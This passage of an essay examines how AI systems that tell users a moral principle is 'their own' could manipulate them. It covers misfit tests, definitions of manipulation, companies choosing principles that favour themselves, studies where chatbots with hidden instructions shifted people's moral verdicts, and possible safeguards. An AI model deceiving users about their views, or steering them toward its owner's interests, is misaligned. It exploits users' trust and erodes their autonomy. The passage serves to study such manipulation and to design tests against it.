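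Disclosure comes last because it ends the deception. The researchers tell Nora that the principle did not come from her answers and ask whether she still holds it. In the invented results used earlier, 60% of people accepted a misfit with attribution and 38% without. If both groups answer again after the disclosure and 38% of each say yes, the label no longer has an effect. If the figures are 50% and 38%, 12 of the original 22 points remain. Some of the people who account for that difference may have found good reasons for the principle, and others may still be influenced by the label.

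The table shows what Nora would probably do in each case.

| Reason for her yes | Judging new cases | Seeing the conflicts | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Condemns most kind lies | Gives up the old judgments | Keeps the principle |
| Noisy judgments | Condemns most kind lies | Calls the old judgments slips | Keeps the principle |
| A different reading | Excuses most kind lies | Denies that there is a conflict | Keeps it as she reads it |
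| Other cases | Excuses kind lies between friends, condemns those by doctors | Narrows the principle | Keeps the narrower version |
| Suggestion | Could go either way | Drops the principle or defers to the label | Drops the principle, unless the influence lasts |

The first two rows differ mainly in the retest. Even with all five measures, researchers sometimes can't classify an individual person's acceptance. They measure suggestion by comparing groups, so they can estimate that the label added 22 acceptances in a hundred without knowing whether Nora's was one of them.

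### Can a false attribution lead to a good revision?

Where Nora found a principle does not settle whether she should accept it. She could have come across the stern principle in a novel or in an argument with Omar, and then revised her judgments for good reasons. Schwitzgebel similarly concedes that a philosopher who adopts a principle to rationalise an earlier judgment may still happen on the truth and defend it soundly.

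Unlike a novel, a false attribution gives her false evidence. She believes that her own judgments support the principle, and if they did, she would have a reason to accept it. The attribution can also distort how she weighs the principle against her judgments, because she will be more reluctant to give up a principle that she thinks has always guided her. Horne and colleagues suggest that people resist outside evidence but revise their beliefs when two of their own beliefs conflict. If they are right, a false attribution could be especially persuasive, because it makes an outside proposal look like one of her own beliefs.

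A reasonable standard is whether Nora would keep the principle if she knew where it came from and could see the cases that conflict with it. If she would, and can explain why the lie to the dying father was wrong, her new view no longer depends on the false claim. But she may have come up with those reasons while she still believed the label, and she can keep them after she stops believing it.

Researchers can test for this by giving people like Omar the lenient principle under the same false label. If people in both groups move equally often towards whichever principle they see, and keep it after learning that the label was false, the label probably caused much of the change. Some of them may still have ended up with better views, but the researchers could have offered each person the same principle honestly, as a suggestion to consider alongside the cases it contradicts.

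## What do these tests reveal about the risk of manipulation?

A company is trying to persuade Nora if it offers her the stern principle as a suggestion and shows her the cases that the principle contradicts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion can work through reasons that people can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often works covertly or exploits weaknesses in how people form judgments. Falsely telling Nora that the stern principle comes from her own answers looks like manipulation, but whether it is depends on how we define manipulation, and perhaps on whether the company knew that the claim was false.

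### Is a false "your principle" manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions under three ideas: manipulation bypasses people's reason, tricks them or puts pressure on them. A popular version of the first idea is that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nora can see the principle and the label, but not that the label is false. If the screen lists her judgments next to the principle, she can check the label in a minute. An honest error is as hidden from her as a lie, so this definition seems to cover both. Other philosophers require the manipulator to hide an intention, which would exclude the error.

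The label gives Nora a reason to accept the principle, by falsely claiming that her own judgments support it. It doesn't bypass her reason as people imagine hypnosis does. Relying on a source isn't irrational either. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept what others tell them without conscious deliberation, and that this doesn't make testimony manipulative. On some weaker versions of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, it is enough that the manipulator deliberately makes people worse at responding to reasons. A misfit test can provide evidence of that effect, but not of the intention. If attribution lowers d′, the label makes people worse at telling which principles their judgments support.

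A deliberately false label fits the trickery account of manipulation best. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but argues against it. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer intends, so an honest error doesn't count.

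Pressure matters less when the system shows only a single screen. The standard example of pressure is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset if he refused. A label doesn't put Nora in that position, but a chatbot might if it keeps rephrasing its question until she agrees, whether or not the principle fits her judgments. When the opponent of abortion in the moral graph trial rejected a card, the chatbot asked again in narrower terms.

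Klenk's own account covers a case between a lie and an honest error. It counts influence as manipulative if it aims at an effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. One example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most, which may work by a trick that nobody planned. A company could choose its principles in the same way, by keeping whichever ones get the most clicks on "yes". It would then keep principles that flatter people but don't fit their judgments, although nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone. Klenk would call this manipulation, but not a purely accidental influence. So a system that selects principles for fit and sometimes fails is making mistakes, while one that selects them for agreement is manipulative, even if both show Nora the same sentence.

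*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system. One is to look at what its designers wanted, and another is to look at its foreseeable effects, as the law does with negligence. A company that has run a misfit test and found that people accept 60% of misfits can foresee that people will often accept a principle its system offers them even when it doesn't fit their own judgments.

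### From susceptibility to risk

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert its influence is, and the harm it does. A misfit test measures how susceptible people are to misfits, not any of these four dimensions, so its result would be the same for an honest system and a dishonest one. But susceptibility can affect a system's incentives. According to the paper, a system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do.

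The number of misfits that people accept also depends on how often the system proposes them:

*misfits accepted* = share of proposals that misfit × share of misfits endorsed

If 20% of a system's proposals are misfits and people endorse 60% of those, they endorse 12 misfits for every 100 proposals. If they also endorse 82% of the fitting principles, as in the invented results used earlier, about 15% of the principles they endorse are misfits.

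Both factors must refer to the same kind of misfit. For example, a test that uses exact reversals might find that people endorse few of them, when the system's real mistakes are near misses that people accept more readily. The second factor will also be higher for a system that has learned which misfits people like.

Harm has to be measured separately from acceptance. If Nora accepts a principle that doesn't fit her own judgments, it has no effect if she closes the page and forgets it, but it could matter a great deal if the system then advises her on what to tell a dying relative. Manipulation can also be wrong without harming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think manipulating people is acceptable whenever it benefits them.

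### How often do systems get people wrong?

The closest evidence on the first factor concerns facts about people, not their moral principles. In *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng gave twelve language models three facts about each of 150 invented users. One user was a software engineer who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. The models did six tasks for each user, such as writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and saying what stressed the user most.

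Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four kinds: stated in the facts, reasonably inferred from them, based on a stereotype, or invented. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotyped or invented. A human independently labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim had support.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since a software engineer may well live in a modern flat. Some of the tasks also invite invention. When the models described the user's home, 58% of their claims were unsupported, compared with 27% when they chose a present. The question about stress, which comes closest to a question about someone's inner life, produced 40%. But when Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and give their reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences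 incorrect. (That is a different standard from "unsupported", so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

A principle-proposal system is closer to the second exercise, because it makes explicit inferences from a person's answers. But a general principle always covers more than the cases it was inferred from, so the low figures may be too optimistic. If people endorse 60% of misfits, a misfit share of 4% would lead to about 2 accepted misfits per 100 proposals, and a share of 42% would lead to about 25. Because this range is so wide, developers need to measure the misfit share for their own system. They can do this without deceiving anyone, by scoring the system's proposals on cases it wasn't given.

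Asking each system how reliable it is isn't a good way to compare them. When the models audited their own answers, those that found the fewest unsupported claims tended to have made the most of them, although twelve models are too few to be sure of the pattern. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge classed 49% of them as unsupported.

Mistakes can also stay in a system's memory. In a small trial with two invented users, GPT-5.5 recorded that one had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. It was instructed to favour keeping old entries, but could remove any that a new message contradicted. If Nora accepts a misfit and the system stores it, later evidence about her may not get it removed.

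### Steering Nora with a principle that fits

A system could score well on both factors and still manipulate people using principles that fit their judgments. Different principles can fit the same judgments equally well, as the two lists inferred from the PRISM data did, so the system can show people whichever principles suit its owner.

The lenient principle that the system first proposed to Nora was "It is all right to lie or break a promise when that spares someone else pain or harm." A second version adds "but only if you gain nothing by it". Nobody gains by lying or breaking a promise in the six original cases that the principle covers, so both versions apply to all six and match Nora's judgment in five. New cases would distinguish the two versions only if the person who lies or breaks a promise to spare someone else also gains by it.

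| New case | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A man tells a friend that her speech went well. It didn't. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A care-home manager tells a woman that her mother has settled in. She hasn't, but the daughter would worry and might move her. | Not wrong | Wrong |
| A company has its chatbot tell lonely subscribers that it missed them. | Not wrong | Wrong |

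A company that sells companion chatbots would prefer Nora to hold the first version. If its system shows her that version, the principle fits her case judgments, the label is accurate and she has good reason to say yes, so the exchange would pass a misfit test.

A system has to break ties between the principles it could show someone, but it doesn't have to break them in its owner's favour. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, see nothing manipulative in deliberately choosing how to present a decision when some choice of presentation is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, or at least mention one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse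 him if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

On Klenk's account, a choice made for the company's benefit is manipulative. It is also a hidden influence if Nora cannot easily learn that there was another version. The trickery account is harder to apply because she may not believe anything false, unless she assumes that the principle she sees is the only one that fits.

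To measure this kind of steering, researchers need pairs of principles that have the same coverage and fit score for a person but give opposite verdicts on further cases. They randomly assign each person one principle from the pair, or none, and present it as the system normally would. Later, they ask everyone to judge the further cases, without mentioning the principle. The analysis should include people who rejected the principle, since leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

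Suppose 62% of people who see the principle without the condition excuse the care-home manager, compared with 45% of those who see it with the condition and 54% of those who see neither version. The choice of version would then have moved verdicts by 17 percentage points. If each person judges one such case, researchers need about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. They could also show the same versions to further groups without the words "your principle", to measure how much of the shift comes from telling people the principle is theirs.

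*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers select the final cases in a similar way. Participants choose between options, and a model puts into words what each choice implies about them, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". At the end, they rate two models' predictions about new pairs of options, chosen because the models' predictions differ. The ratings show which model participants find more accurate, but a steering test would also have to show whether either model had changed their preferences.

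Auditors could check the system for bias without recruiting participants. They would give it many sets of judgments that two principles fit equally well, and count how often it shows the principle that favours the system's owner. A share far above half would be suspicious unless it had a harmless explanation, such as a tendency to select shorter principles.

### Chatbots that changed people's moral judgments

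Two experiments published in April 2026 show that a chatbot can move people's verdicts on moral cases. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from utilitarian principles, under which the rightness of an act depends on its effect on overall well-being, and the other from deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Participants discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the chatbots and decided after each discussion whether the act was appropriate.

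In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has a large benefit, so the utilitarian and deontological approaches conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either approach. A person's utilitarian score is the share of harmful acts she rejects when the benefit is small, minus the share she rejects when it is large. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits scores 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Her deontological score is the share she rejects when the benefit is large, divided by one minus her utilitarian score, which gives 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83.

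In the larger study, the researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to use one of the chatbots or to judge the dilemmas alone. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations compared with the group without a chatbot. A random person from the utilitarian chatbot group would score higher than a random person from the group without one about 68% of the time. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian ones by 0.75.

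These participants had just discussed the dilemmas they were judging, so some may have taken the chatbot's advice on each case without changing their general outlook. The smaller study is better evidence of a lasting change. Its 124 participants judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two chatbot groups still differed at that point, by 0.53 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.73 in utilitarian ones, down from 0.90 and 0.98 right after the discussions. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how much each group would have changed without one. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots probably caused the difference between the groups.

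The deontological chatbot may also have influenced opinions on matters it never discussed. In the larger study, Lyu and colleagues linked the chatbot's effect on deontological scores to lower support for ten of eleven proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. The link comes from a mediation analysis, which can mislead if something else affects both the scores and the opinions.

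In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used much shorter conversations. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above five and raise any rating below five. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

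When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Average ratings hardly changed in the neutral rounds.

The lasting effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. An average over all the neutral rounds hides that drift because the falls in high ratings and the rises in low ones offset each other. When Teng and colleagues separated the high and low ratings, they still found an immediate effect of the chatbot. But over the following two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell too, so part of the difference may have disappeared by the end. In this check, they compared the first ratings with the second and the second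 with the third, but not the first with the third.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something.

Both experiments tested persuasion, not false attribution. The chatbots offered considerations about particular cases and were not instructed to tell people that they already held a principle. People who changed their verdicts may have done so for good reasons, but someone who accepts an ill-fitting principle because it is labeled as hers has a false belief about what she thought before.

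The results matter for how a misfit test measures fit. If a system discusses the cases with Nora while it collects her judgments, it can shift them towards the principle it later proposes. The principle will then have a high fit score because the system helped produce the judgments. Researchers should therefore collect the judgments they use for scoring before Nora talks to the system.

### When the system knows someone well

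Neither experiment gave the chatbot a profile of the person's values. Yun and colleagues worry that chatbots with such a profile could use "weaponized empathy" to steer people and extract information from them. They argue that people can detect a human's ulterior motives through cues such as facial expressions, and that someone who deceives a friend risks losing the friendship. A chatbot has no facial expressions and does not face that risk.

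This argument is about what could happen, since their own chatbot had no hidden aim, but their participants' responses gave it some support. By the end, 13 of the 20 thought that AI could understand human values. Most (70%) had not felt uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 85% were concerned about companies building profiles of people's values. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its participants were fairly comfortable with an AI company having its own system's inferences about them (an average of 3.75 out of 5), but worried that advertisers would exploit inferences about their weak points, such as health conditions.

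Accurate moral profiles make this kind of manipulation easier. A company that knows Nora excuses kind lies can present its own lies as kind. Its system would get a perfect result on a misfit test if the system never proposed a misfit and users would have rejected any misfit they were shown. The company would then have the profiles it needed to manipulate them.

### Can real users argue back?

Misfit tests may exaggerate the danger. A participant typically reads one sentence and clicks one of two buttons. A real user can ask why the system attributed the principle to her, bring up the beaten pupil, ask for a different principle or ignore it. She may also think harder about a principle she plans to live with than about one in a paid study. If half of the people who accept a misfit with one click would reject it after a short conversation, an endorsement rate of 60% would fall to 30%.

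However, the participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could argue back, and their judgments still shifted. They averaged only two or three exchanges with the chatbot per dilemma, and may not have cared much about invented dilemmas. But a conversation also lets a chatbot answer objections. The doctoral student in Yun and colleagues' study gave up his own rating only after reading the AI's explanation. Nora also can't argue with a principle until she notices that something is wrong with it.

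Researchers can find out which effect is stronger by giving a random half of participants a chat window before they answer. The chatbot would defend the principle in some chats and help the person test it in others. For a product that offers only a button, though, the button-only test is the realistic one.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence partly because it puts the burden on victims, who have to learn to spot it. Many safeguards also put the burden on the user, so it makes sense to begin with what the company can do. If it scores every principle on new cases and discards the ones that fit badly, fewer bad fits will reach Nora, and she won't have to be vigilant. Sun and colleagues also recommend that systems record whether each item in memory is something the user stated, an inference with evidence, or a guess.

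The system can show on screen which judgments support a principle and which conflict with it. Indirect evidence suggests that this may help. Quotations helped people catch some of ASPECT's mistakes, and reading about the transplant case made people less willing to endorse saving the most lives by any means. But the doctoral student's case suggests that one-sided explanations can do harm. Yun and colleagues therefore propose that systems give reasons for and against each inference, show how uncertain it is and link to the relevant conversations, though they haven't tested this. Seeing five conflicting judgments should help Nora reject the stern principle. Showing conflicts won't help her notice if the system slants her choice between the two lenient versions, because both conflict with the same judgment.

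Showing people rival principles could reveal manipulation, especially if the system also shows a case on which the principles disagree, such as that of the care-home manager. Rivals should also help people spot principles that don't fit their own judgments, since students could usually pick their own personality profile from a pair. But a system that chooses the rivals can pair the principle it favours with an unattractive one, so it would be safer for a different system or an outside auditor to supply them.

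Yun and colleagues also suggest that a system first ask users what they think. Nora would then have her own sentence to compare with the system's version. But many people can't state the principles behind their judgments, as Cushman and colleagues found, so her sentence might be vague or fit her judgments less well than the system's. The *From Weights to Words* experiment reverses the order. The model proposes an inference and preselects a level, which the participant can adjust. This is easier, but people may leave the preselected answer unchanged. Researchers could assign the two orders at random and compare how well the resulting principles match people's judgments on new cases.

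Finally, a product could include occasional decoys. Nora would agree to this when she signs up, and the system would identify each decoy as soon as she had answered, because she could otherwise keep a false view of her own position for a week or more. The company would get a running estimate of how many misfits its users accept. Users who don't expect decoys would probably accept more misfits than the estimate, and no experiment has yet shown that decoys make people more careful about other principles. Decoys also don't protect against a slanted choice, since someone who catches every decoy can still accept a fitting principle that the company picked for its own benefit.
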